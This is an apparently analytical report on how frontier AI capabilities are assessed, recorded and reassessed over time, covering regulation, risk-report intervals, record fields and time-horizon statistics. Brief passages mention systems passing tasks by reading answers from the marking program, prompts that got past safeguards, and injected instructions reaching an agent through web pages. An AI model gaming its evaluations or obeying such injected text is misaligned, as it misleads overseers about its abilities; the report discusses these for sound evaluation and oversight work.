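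Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search the human side of these conversations for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the danger in practice, but concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

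Anthropic therefore raised its February verdict on the risk its models had posed, from "very low" to "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this a quiet retroactive downgrade. The misalignment rating changed because of what Anthropic had learned about its models' behaviour, whereas the February verdict was wrong because the report had not considered the contractor platforms. Repeated tests of the models' knowledge of biology would not have revealed that omission.

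Anthropic had also changed some of the thresholds between the two reports. The threshold for new kinds of weapons had applied to AI that could "significantly help" well-resourced groups, but now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The August report judged that the models might provide significant uplift to well-resourced groups but did not meet the new definition. The narrower wording may be justified, but a trigger gives less protection if the developer can move it when a model gets close. The blogger thezvi makes this objection and expects developers to keep moving thresholds whenever crossing one looks harmless to them.

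### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI combines all three kinds of rule. A company that signs it has to assess a model fully before putting it on the EU market and send the results to the EU's AI Office in a model report. Throughout the model's life, the company also runs lighter tests at trigger points it sets in advance, which can be based on time, training compute, stage of development, number of users, computing power per task or the tools available to the model.

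The company has to update the model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. This could happen because of further training, new tools, more computing power or a serious incident. If the company makes the change on purpose, it has to finish updating the report before it puts the changed model on the market. For its most capable models, it also has to send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the six-month update if nothing relevant has changed, or if it will put a more capable model on the market within a month.

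This is close to the combination needed to address the failures above. However, the company still decides whether its own case has weakened and chooses its own trigger points.

California's Senate Bill 53 mainly uses events to trigger new reports. A large developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, and must explain in its published framework how it decides that a modification is substantial. It must also review the framework every year. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must report it to the appropriate authority within 24 hours.

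California's law sets no date for retesting a released model that the developer hasn't changed. The developer doesn't have to publish a new report just because outsiders build a scaffold that makes the model far better at hacking. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

In a proposal for federal legislation, Anthropic (2026) recommended a risk report at least every six months, and more often if AI progress accelerates. The proposal would also require a system card when a company releases a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability. This trigger is sensible because weaker safeguards can raise the danger even if the new model can do no more than the old one.

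### Internal models between the dates

Many of these duties begin when a company makes a model available to other people. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026) examines how this affects models that companies use only internally. One problem it identifies is that laws check compliance at particular moments, while internal systems change continuously. A company might assess its research agent in January, retrain it in February and give it access to more computers in March, all without releasing it.

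California's law partly addresses this. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the summary can only be as informative as the assessments the company has done. In the EU, the six-month updates apply to models already on the market.

Company policies can go further than the law, and Anthropic's does by including some internal models in its reports. But a company may make weaker promises in the document it uses to comply with the law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of criticisms from Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic's separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use.

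Anthropic's models changed quickly after the August report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) summarises an 11-week investigation by METR, which had access to internal data. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Such self-reports are weak evidence of actual productivity, but the dates are clear enough to show that two newer models had finished training within about three months of the coverage date. The next regular report might not appear until February 2027.

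METR runs a second cycle of assessment from outside Anthropic. In May it reviewed part of the February report (METR, 2026), and on 5 November it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In the November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, though METR could disclose whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

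METR also ran an assessment across several companies in 2026. Unlike separate company cycles, a shared date prevents developers from choosing a moment that suits them and lets readers compare the companies. But METR still needs the companies to grant access, and a thorough review takes time. Its November verdict came 16 weeks after the coverage date, too late to influence how Anthropic used the July models.

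A few days later Anthropic changed its own conclusion. The threshold concerns AI that doubles the pace at which AI improves, and the policy counts it as met if the company observes or expects such a doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, with a filing from the next day. In the system card, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, although the assessment was uncertain. In the filing, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

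As Zinner points out, both can be true. A trigger based on expectations goes off before the dangerous model exists, when there is still time to prepare, but the expectation may be wrong or may come late. In the version of its safety roadmap dated 19 October, Anthropic still described such automation as plausible "as soon as early 2027". Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that by the end of November the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A pause on general release leaves open how the company would assess the models it kept using internally.

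### How long the interval can be

A developer can estimate the longest safe interval from its current distance to a threshold. Suppose its best model can complete tasks that take a skilled person h hours, and the threshold is H hours. Later enhancements, such as better scaffolds, multiply the ability by g, and successive models double it every d months. After t months, the developer's strongest system can then do tasks of

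g × h × 2^(t/d) hours.

Setting this equal to H and solving for t gives the latest date for the next assessment:

t = d × log₂(H / (g × h)).

With h = 10 hours, g = 1.5, d = 4 months and H = 40 hours,

t = 4 × log₂(40 / 15) ≈ 5.7 months.

A doubling time of four months is close to several recent estimates for frontier models. On these figures, even the six-month limit in Anthropic's policy and the EU Code would be slightly too long. If g × h already equals or exceeds H, the formula gives zero or a negative number, and the developer has to reassess immediately.

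The measured ability is uncertain, so a careful developer would set h to the upper end of its confidence interval. It should also consider a shorter doubling time d, since the pace can change. METR estimated that Anthropic's score on a general capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. An index score doesn't convert directly into hours, but a speed-up of that size would cut the doubling time roughly in half. The next table shows how much the interval between assessments shrinks.

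| Doubling time | h = 10 hours | h = 15 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5.7 months | 3.3 months |
| 3 months | 4.2 months | 2.5 months |
| 2 months | 2.8 months | 1.7 months |

A developer needs the results and the stronger safeguards by these dates. If the assessment takes one month and the safeguards take two, the developer has to begin work three months earlier. In the original example, this means the next assessment has to start in 2.7 months. With a two-month doubling time, it should already have started.

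The formula also assumes smooth growth, but new models arrive in steps. The jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was much larger than the one from Mythos 5 to Model 2, and a large jump could cross the threshold well before the calculated date. A developer that uses the formula to set its calendar therefore also needs a rule that triggers an assessment for each new model. Estimates of d often come from tests that used the best scaffolds of their time, so multiplying by g may count some improvements twice. This would make the interval somewhat too short, which is safer than making it too long.

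The doubling term describes progress across a developer's successive models. A frozen model's weights don't change, so the term drops out and the model's ability is g × h. In the example that is 15 hours, and the model would reach the 40-hour threshold only if enhancements multiplied its original ability by 4 instead of 1.5. That might take years, or it might happen as soon as someone combines a new scaffold with a much larger budget. The developer of a frozen model therefore learns more from tracking enhancements than from tracking elapsed time.

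## What a record of a system's capabilities should contain

A capability state record is the dated document that sets out what a system could do, the evidence for it and the conclusion the assessors drew. Without a clear account of the previous test, testing the system again is of little use. People may read the record months later, when the system has changed and the staff who tested it have moved on, so it must let them identify the system tested, repeat the test and see what has changed.

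Each field in the record prevents a particular mistake, and published reports provide examples of most of them.

### The system and the test

The record should begin with the exact configuration, naming the model snapshot and the version of every other part. A product name isn't enough, because companies often keep the name while changing the model behind it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had served ten successive releases under the name deepseek-chat over nineteen months, so a record with only that name wouldn't show which release was tested.

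The record should also state which version of a test was used. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. It traces the score to accuracy on one part of MATH-500, a particular version of the benchmark, in a collection of tests by the company Artificial Analysis. Someone who ran a different part of MATH would get a different score and might wrongly conclude that the model had changed.

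The answer format of a test can hide progress. In OpenAI's report on its o3 model, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory problems. OpenAI had asked for a single correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder format in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier format may have been saturated. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended format when OpenAI wrote its report, but a note on the choice of format would still have helped readers interpret the equal scores.

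The record also has to describe the elicitation: the prompts, any fine-tuning, the number of attempts, the token limit and the staff time. Otherwise a later assessor can't tell whether a higher score came from a better model or from more effort by the testers. These details are easy to get wrong. Six days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected "a 1M token limit" in one passage to "an unlimited token budget". Anyone repeating the work with the limit as first printed might have got a lower score without knowing why.

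Most published results lack this information. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. The most common omissions were the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. None of the results on agent benchmarks included the test plan or the limits on the agent. The collection is largely automated, so it may have missed documents that gave some of these settings.

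### The result and its context

The record should give each score with an uncertainty interval and the number of tasks and runs behind it, so that readers don't mistake random variation for a change in the system. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) expect the average and best scores to be the most informative in most cases. The average describes typical behaviour, and the best score matters because a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm.

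Comparing a system's score with people's scores shows how good it is. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six chemistry and biology tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three. On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version of the test than the model had. The record should therefore state who the people were, how many took part and how their test differed from the model's.

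Assessors usually know of flaws that a later reader is unlikely to guess, such as ambiguous tasks, answers available online or a success rate that was still rising when the budget ran out. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025. Eighteen acknowledged limitations, but mostly in general terms. A general warning that benchmarks are imperfect doesn't help a reader decide whether to trust a particular score.

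The record should also list the safeguards active during each test, because refusals can lower a score. Removing the safeguards may lower it too. In OpenAI's report on o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them on two chemical and biological tests. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing a system both with and without its safeguards.

### The judgement and how long it lasts

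A record should state the capability threshold, the safety margin and the result that would count as too close to the threshold, all fixed before the test. Otherwise, the developer can decide what the score means after seeing it. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test, and the developer declares in advance that a score below 60% from the AI system will be strong evidence against expert-level ability. A higher score will only be a reason for more testing, because the questions are much easier than real laboratory work.

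The record should state who reached the conclusion, by name or role, how long they had to study the results, and any serious disagreement. The time matters because a developer under pressure to release may have given its assessors only two days. Recorded disagreement is useful later because it is often about the weakest part of the argument. Outside assessors should also state who chose them, who paid them and what access they had. Only 3 of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined covered matters such as selection, contracts and conflicts of interest, and those 3 mostly described the people in human comparison groups, not the assessors.

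The record should also list what has changed since the previous one, in the threshold as well as in the system. For example, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 prints the old wording of its threshold for new kinds of weapons beside the narrower wording discussed earlier. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, and readers can compare the two texts and decide whether they agree.

Finally, the record should contain an expiry date and the triggers that would make it expire sooner. Staufer and colleagues suggest triggers such as substantial fine-tuning, a changed component or use in a new setting. None of the 20 reports had any, so later readers have to guess whether the conclusion still applies, usually without knowing what has changed.

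### What existing formats leave out

Several formats already cover parts of such a record. Model cards date from 2019 and give basic facts about a model and its performance. System cards grew out of them and are much longer. STREAM, a checklist of 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, draws on consultations with 23 experts, including some from AI companies. An audit card describes the people and circumstances behind an assessment. Evaluation Cards, released in June 2026, is an online tool that combines published results with information about the benchmarks and models.

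| Format | What it covers well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model card (2019) | Basic facts about the model, its uses and its results | Elicitation, budget, safeguards in force, danger threshold, expiry |
| System card with changelog | Tests, safeguards, conclusions, corrections to the document | A fixed set of fields; usually expiry conditions and a way to match the results to the model in use |
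| STREAM | Test design, elicitation, uncertainty, human comparison, dissent | Changes since the last record, expiry and triggers |
| Audit card | Who did the assessment, their access and pay, limitations, expiry conditions | Details specific to each kind of test, which it leaves to other guides |
| Evaluation Cards | Exact benchmark and measure, settings, source of each score | Danger threshold, margin and a conclusion about the system's risk |

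A complete record could take its technical fields from STREAM, and its expiry conditions and details of the assessors from audit cards. It would still need a section on changes, for which Anthropic's system card is a reasonable template.

Developers do not completely fill in even the existing formats. Reed and colleagues compared the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, which did not exist when the developers wrote them. Seven of the 23 criteria went unmet in all three reports. None of the reports included an example question, full details of the elicitation, or a description of what results would have shown its conclusion to be wrong. These were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025, so others at the time were probably worse.

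STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a report could meet every criterion while describing a bad test, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. The standard is still useful, because a reader can recognise a bad test from an honest description of it.

A longer report isn't necessarily more useful. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. At 250 words a minute, a card of that length takes about two hours to read. Companies also choose different tests, or run the same test with different settings, so someone who reads several cards may still be unable to compare the models.

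STREAM requires the essential information to be in one document, so that readers don't have to look for it in other papers. This makes the document longer, so a sensible compromise is to start with a page or two of standard fields, followed by the supporting evidence. Evaluation Cards similarly offers a plain-language summary and a more technical view of the same data. It also leaves missing fields visibly empty, which makes gaps easier to notice than in a long report.

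### Matching the tested model to the one in use

A complete record of a model is much less useful if nobody outside the company can tell whether customers are using that model. Abraham and Bucknall call any change that affects users a "silent update" unless the company discloses it and links it to a named version and date. A new safety filter can be a silent update even if the weights stay the same.

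The study covered nine companies that provide their own models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use a model. These were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It also covered seven hosts, which run models from several developers for customers: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

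The researchers asked 29 questions about each provider, covering version names, records of changes, differences between the chatbot and the API, retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and support for outside monitoring. They asked four separate questions about the hosts. They drew the answers from public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access. Before recording that no provider met a criterion, they searched current and archived documents for a counterexample.

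The providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. Meta scored lowest with 8 and OpenAI highest with 23. Cohere scored 22, but two questions did not apply to it, so as a share of the available points it was slightly ahead of OpenAI. These are some of the individual results:

| What the provider does | Providers out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Uses dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
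| Documents how customers can stay on one fixed version | 5 |
| Publishes which fixed version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| Names the exact version in its safety evaluation | 1, partly |
| Lets outsiders match the served model to its published evaluation | 0 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives results for gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, but the API uses dated names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't specify which dated version produced the results.

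Anthropic came closest to providing the link. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, and the API offers that snapshot under a fixed name. But some scores for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Taking the highest score is a sensible way to look for the most a model can do, but readers can't tell which version achieved each score. Reporting the released version's own score alongside the highest would solve this.

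Even a correct model name is only a label returned by the company's API, and Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to check that the weights, instructions and filters behind it are the ones the company tested. The same name can also refer to different systems on different hosts. Azure applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default that OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI discloses the numerical precision of the gpt-oss-120b weights it stores, but Groq, which serves the same model, does not.

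Six of the seven hosts met three of the four criteria for hosts, and Fireworks AI met two. Replicate had the best method of identifying versions. It labels each one with a content hash, a short code computed from the files, so changing a file changes the code. An assessor who records the hash can later request exactly the same version. This shows that it is practical to give each version a fixed identifier, although customers still have to trust the host to run the files that match the hash.

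Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger to replace vague terms such as "material change":

- A capability trigger would require a full new evaluation. It would apply if scores on a set of benchmarks moved beyond a limit, refusals changed significantly or a new dangerous ability appeared.
- A drift trigger would require the company to update its documents. It would apply if the model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts changed by more than a set amount.
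- A component trigger would require the company to log and disclose a change to anything around the model, such as its instructions, filters, tools or computing budget, within a fixed time.

The thresholds are only illustrative. Companies might also tune their systems to the fixed prompts while other behaviour drifted. Changing the prompts regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

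The study also has limits. One person did all the scoring, and a co-author checked whether the evidence justified the scores but did not score the providers independently. The paper says in one place that four providers document changes in behaviour, and in another that three do, so a difference of a point or two between companies means little. The study covers only what outsiders could see at the time, so a zero doesn't show that a company keeps no internal records. Meta's API was partly closed to the researchers, which may have lowered its score. The finding that no provider offers a full link is more reliable than the ranking, because a single counterexample would have disproved it and the researchers looked for one.

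### A worked example

Suppose a company sells a coding agent and decides to strengthen its safeguards if the agent can solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks. It keeps a margin of 10 points, so the upper end of the 95% interval for the agent's success rate must stay below 30%. The company assesses the agent in March. In June it adds a web browser and raises the budget, and either change alone requires a new record. All the figures are invented.

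| Field | 2 March 2026 | 1 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Snapshot 0220 | Unchanged |
| Scaffold and tools | Scaffold 3.1, command line, file editor | Web browser added |
| Budget per task | 2 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
| Elicitation | 60 staff hours, refusals removed for hacking tasks | 25 more hours, mostly on the browser |
| Hacking test, version 2, 100 tasks | 12% (7–20%) | 31% (23–41%) |
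| Same test, 10 million tokens, no browser | Not run | 19% (13–28%) |
| Software repair test, 100 tasks | 78% (69–85%) | Not repeated, old result lapsed |
| Security quiz, model alone, 200 questions | 61% (54–67%) | Old result still valid |
| Human comparison, hacking test | 10 professionals without web access solved 45% | Lapsed |
| Known flaws | Success still rising at 2 million tokens | Solutions to 4 tasks were online, so the team blocked those pages |
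| Safeguards | Filter on users' messages stopped 97% of test attacks | Filter does not read web pages, old result lapsed |
| Threshold and margin | 40%, with a margin of 10 points | Unchanged |
| Conclusion | Below the threshold | Cannot rule out reaching the threshold, stronger safeguards needed |
| Author and dissent | Assessment team; one member thought the budget too small | Assessment team; no dissent |
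| Expiry | 1 September, or new weights, a new tool or a budget above 4 million tokens | 1 September, or new weights, a new tool or a budget above 20 million tokens |

The quiz result is still valid because the weights are the same and the model took the quiz without tools. The software repair result is out of date as an estimate of what the agent can do now, but it is still useful as a minimum, because a customer who doesn't use the browser and stops at 2 million tokens will still get about 78%. The old hacking result is also only a minimum now, so it can no longer serve as evidence that the agent can't do much.

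The human comparison is no longer valid because the professionals worked without web access, which the agent now has. The company could repeat it with web access, using the same professionals or new participants. The filter also needs a new test, because harmful instructions can now reach the agent through a web page without appearing in a user's message.

The new score of 31% is below the threshold, but its interval runs up to 41%, so the company can't claim the agent is safely below it. The extra run without the browser helps explain the increase. The larger budget seems to account for some of the increase, but the intervals for 12% and 19% overlap, and the team would learn more by comparing the results task by task. The June team would have known from the March note on dissent to look at the budget first.

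Under Abraham and Bucknall's proposal, the browser and the larger budget would each set off a component trigger, which requires only disclosure. The 19-point rise could set off a capability trigger, but only if someone reran the hacking test. The triggers in this company's record are stricter because they require a new assessment as soon as the company adds the tool.

### What a company may keep secret

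A complete record would contain details that could help an attacker, such as prompts that got past the safeguards or steps for modifying a virus. It might also reveal trade secrets. Publishing all the test questions would let developers train later models on them, deliberately or by accident, which would ruin the test.

McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to leave out such details if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that party in the report. They also show how to publish a dangerous question safely. Their example removes the name of the virus and the laboratory steps but keeps the type of task, the approximate length of a good answer and a note that the question is of about average difficulty, so readers can still judge how demanding the test is.

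Most of the other fields can be public, because the date, snapshot, number of tasks, token limit, threshold and triggers would do little to help someone build a weapon. A very high score might draw attention to a dangerous model, but then the company can publish its conclusion instead and have an independent party confirm the score.

The value of that confirmation depends on the independent party, so the questions about access, selection and pay are important here too. Readers also need to know whether the missing material matters, and METR was free to tell them this in its review of Anthropic's risk report.

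A company could also publish a content hash of the full, secret record on the day it signs it. A regulator who later obtained the record could use the hash to check whether anyone had altered it since then, but not whether it was accurate.

Outsiders can check a record most directly by repeating a test. In March, an outsider could have run the coding agent on the same software repair tasks with the published settings. A result far outside 69–85% would have suggested that the agent or the test differed from the one in the record. The hacking test would have been harder to check, because customers can't buy the version without refusals.

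Many companies' terms of service hinder such checks. Six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's study either prohibit benchmarking or restrict competing uses so broadly that the restriction might cover benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider.

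## Comparing assessments made at different times

Even if a good record shows how the earlier assessors ran their test, the later assessors may have run a different one. For example, METR (2026) changed its test after first estimating GPT-5's time horizon at 138 minutes, meaning that GPT-5 could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. It later estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes on the new test. That is 2.3 times GPT-5's first estimate, but Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's when both were measured on the old test (289 and 138 minutes), and only 1.5 times as long when both were measured on the new one (320 and 214 minutes).

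### What changes besides the system

The old test had 170 tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, some of which had confusing instructions or scoring errors. The new version is probably better, partly because it has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. But it measures something slightly different. When METR tested the same models on the new version, the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

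METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which AISI developed. To see how much this mattered, it ran five models on the old tasks in both. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect. Most of these differences could be due to chance. But in a task-by-task comparison, o3 and GPT-4o scored higher in Vivaria, and METR suspects that its scaffold suited them slightly better. On the new tasks, o3's horizons were almost the same in the two programs, at 116 and 119 minutes.

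A larger token budget can matter much more. In the AISI experiments described earlier, raising the budget lifted the best models' 80% horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. Anyone who compared a low-budget result from one year with a high-budget result from the next would credit the new model with a gain that the old one might also have made with the larger budget.

The scoring rules can also change, especially those for cheating. Suppose a system solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 30, and passes the other 20 by finding the answers in the marking program. It scores 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if the assessors leave those tasks out. If its predecessor solved 50 tasks and never cheated, it scores 50% under all three rules, so the improvement is 0, 20 or 12.5 percentage points.

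Leaked questions also raise scores. If a share c of the questions has leaked and the model gets all of those right, then a system with a true success rate of s will score

c + (1 − c)s.

The programming assistant's security score rose from 40% to 55% between March and September. Leaks could explain the whole rise if a quarter of the tasks were online and the assistant got all of those right while still scoring 40% on the rest, since 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.55. Assessors can check for this by writing new tasks of the same kind and seeing whether the assistant does worse on them.

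A saturated test hides gains in ability. Under the formula from educational testing given earlier, raising a score from 95% to 99.3% takes about as much extra ability as raising it from 27% to 73%. But the first gain is about 4 points, so a few errors in the answer key could hide it completely.

The best way to fix most of these problems is to run the old system again under the new conditions. METR did this for 14 of the 33 models it had measured. It could not rerun them all, because some were no longer available and the oldest would have needed substantial changes to the scaffold. In its long-term trend, METR therefore combined new figures for recent models with old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. A developer has less excuse for such gaps, since it can keep its old snapshots.

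### The time horizon

When the test has to change, assessors need a scale that works across different tests. The time horizon uses the time people take to complete a task. METR typically has about four software engineers attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

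METR then fits a curve to each model's results. If t is the time a task takes a person and h is the model's 50% horizon, then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The exponent b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = (h/t)^b.

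Anyone who knows two horizons for the same model can work out b. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original figures for that model as 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4, so

b = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.585.

A success rate of 95% means odds of 19, which gives a 95% horizon of

289 / 19^(1/0.585) ≈ 1.9 minutes.

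The same calculation is possible for GPT-5, for which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reports horizons of 137 and 25 minutes.

| Success rate | GPT-5 (b ≈ 0.815) | Claude Opus 4.5 (b ≈ 0.585) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 95%, extrapolated | 3.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| 99%, extrapolated | 29 seconds | 7 seconds |

If these curves were right, Opus 4.5 would fail one in twenty tasks that take a person two minutes, and GPT-5 would be more reliable on tasks shorter than about 20 minutes. That is hard to believe, since Opus 4.5 does so much better on long tasks, and there are good reasons to distrust the last two rows.

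The value of b depends on the 50% and 80% horizons, which are both uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Even if the estimate of that horizon were exactly right, an 80% horizon of 40 minutes instead of 27 would raise b to 0.70 and the 95% horizon to 4.3 minutes, more than twice the first estimate of it.

The curve may also have the wrong shape. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI systems. Opus 4.5's 80% and 95% horizons lie at opposite ends of this range. Where success barely depends on task length, a small error in the success rate causes a large error in the horizon.

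Failures on very short tasks may have little to do with how long the tasks are. The formula assumes that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. But if 5% of the short tasks had faulty scoring, no system could score above 95% on them. A customer who needs 95% reliability would learn more from running a few hundred short tasks and counting the failures.

Giving every model the same b removes the strange reversal between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, because the curves can no longer cross. Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared b also predicted results on unseen tasks better than separate values did on 11 of 12 measures. Their own models, which let the curve flatten between 2 and 30 minutes, predicted better still.

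The flat stretch also affects comparisons between dates. A model whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they calculated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, the rescaled results almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore represent the growth in ability well even where its figures in minutes are wrong.

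### Doubling times

A doubling time turns a series of horizons into a rate of progress. If the horizon grows from h₁ to h₂ over m months, then

doubling time = m / log₂(h₂/h₁).

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives rounded horizons of 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later. These figures imply a doubling time of three months. But David Rein of METR calls the measurement "extremely noisy," and METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Even if the figure for GPT-5 were exact, the doubling time could be anything from about 1.3 to 8 months.

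METR instead fits a line through many models, which reduces the noise but leaves the result dependent on the tasks. Its January revision cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which raises the yearly growth in horizons from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The estimate for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises yearly growth from 10-fold to 17-fold. The result also depends on which models are included, and METR may skip some releases because it has limited staff, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

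Errors in the human times affect doubling times less than they affect horizons. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles, but the ratio h₂/h₁ stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on a forum, tested this with METR's data. Lengthening or shortening all the human times by as much as individual people typically differ changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR also ignores the people who tried a task and failed, who would presumably have needed longer, and taking them into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. None of the variations changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

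ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error that grows with the length of the task. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best engineers, who work faster than most. Suppose a model's horizon rose from 1 to 8 hours in a year by METR's measurements, but an ordinary engineer would need 16 hours for the tasks METR recorded as taking 8. The horizon would then have doubled four times instead of three, so the doubling time would be three months instead of four. Checking this would require data on who attempted which task.

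### Linking tests through shared models

A capability index doesn't need human times. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one scale so that people can compare models over time, even models that never took the same test. It relies on the same kind of formula as educational testing, applied to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(a(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a and σ have the same meaning as before. A computer looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once.

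An invented example shows how the links work.

| | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (2024) | 50% | Not taken |
| Model B (2025) | 88% | 27% |
| Model C (2026) | Not taken | 73% |

Models A and C have no test in common, but both share one with model B. For simplicity, let a be 1 for both tests. The difference in capability between two models is then the difference in their log-odds (the natural logarithm of their odds) on a shared test. On test X, model A's log-odds are 0 and model B's are about 2, so B is 2 units ahead of A. On test Y, B's log-odds are about −1 and C's are about +1, so C is 2 units ahead of B. C is therefore 4 units ahead of A, and the formula predicts that C would score about 98% on test X.

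Errors accumulate along such a chain. If each link has a standard error of 0.3 units, the comparison between A and C has a standard error of √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42. An error in a linking model's score also changes the estimates for other models. If the answers to test Y had leaked before B's training and raised B's score from 27% to 50%, C would appear to be only 1 unit ahead of B and 3 ahead of A, although C's own result had not changed. Real indices contain many overlapping tests, so a single bad link matters less.

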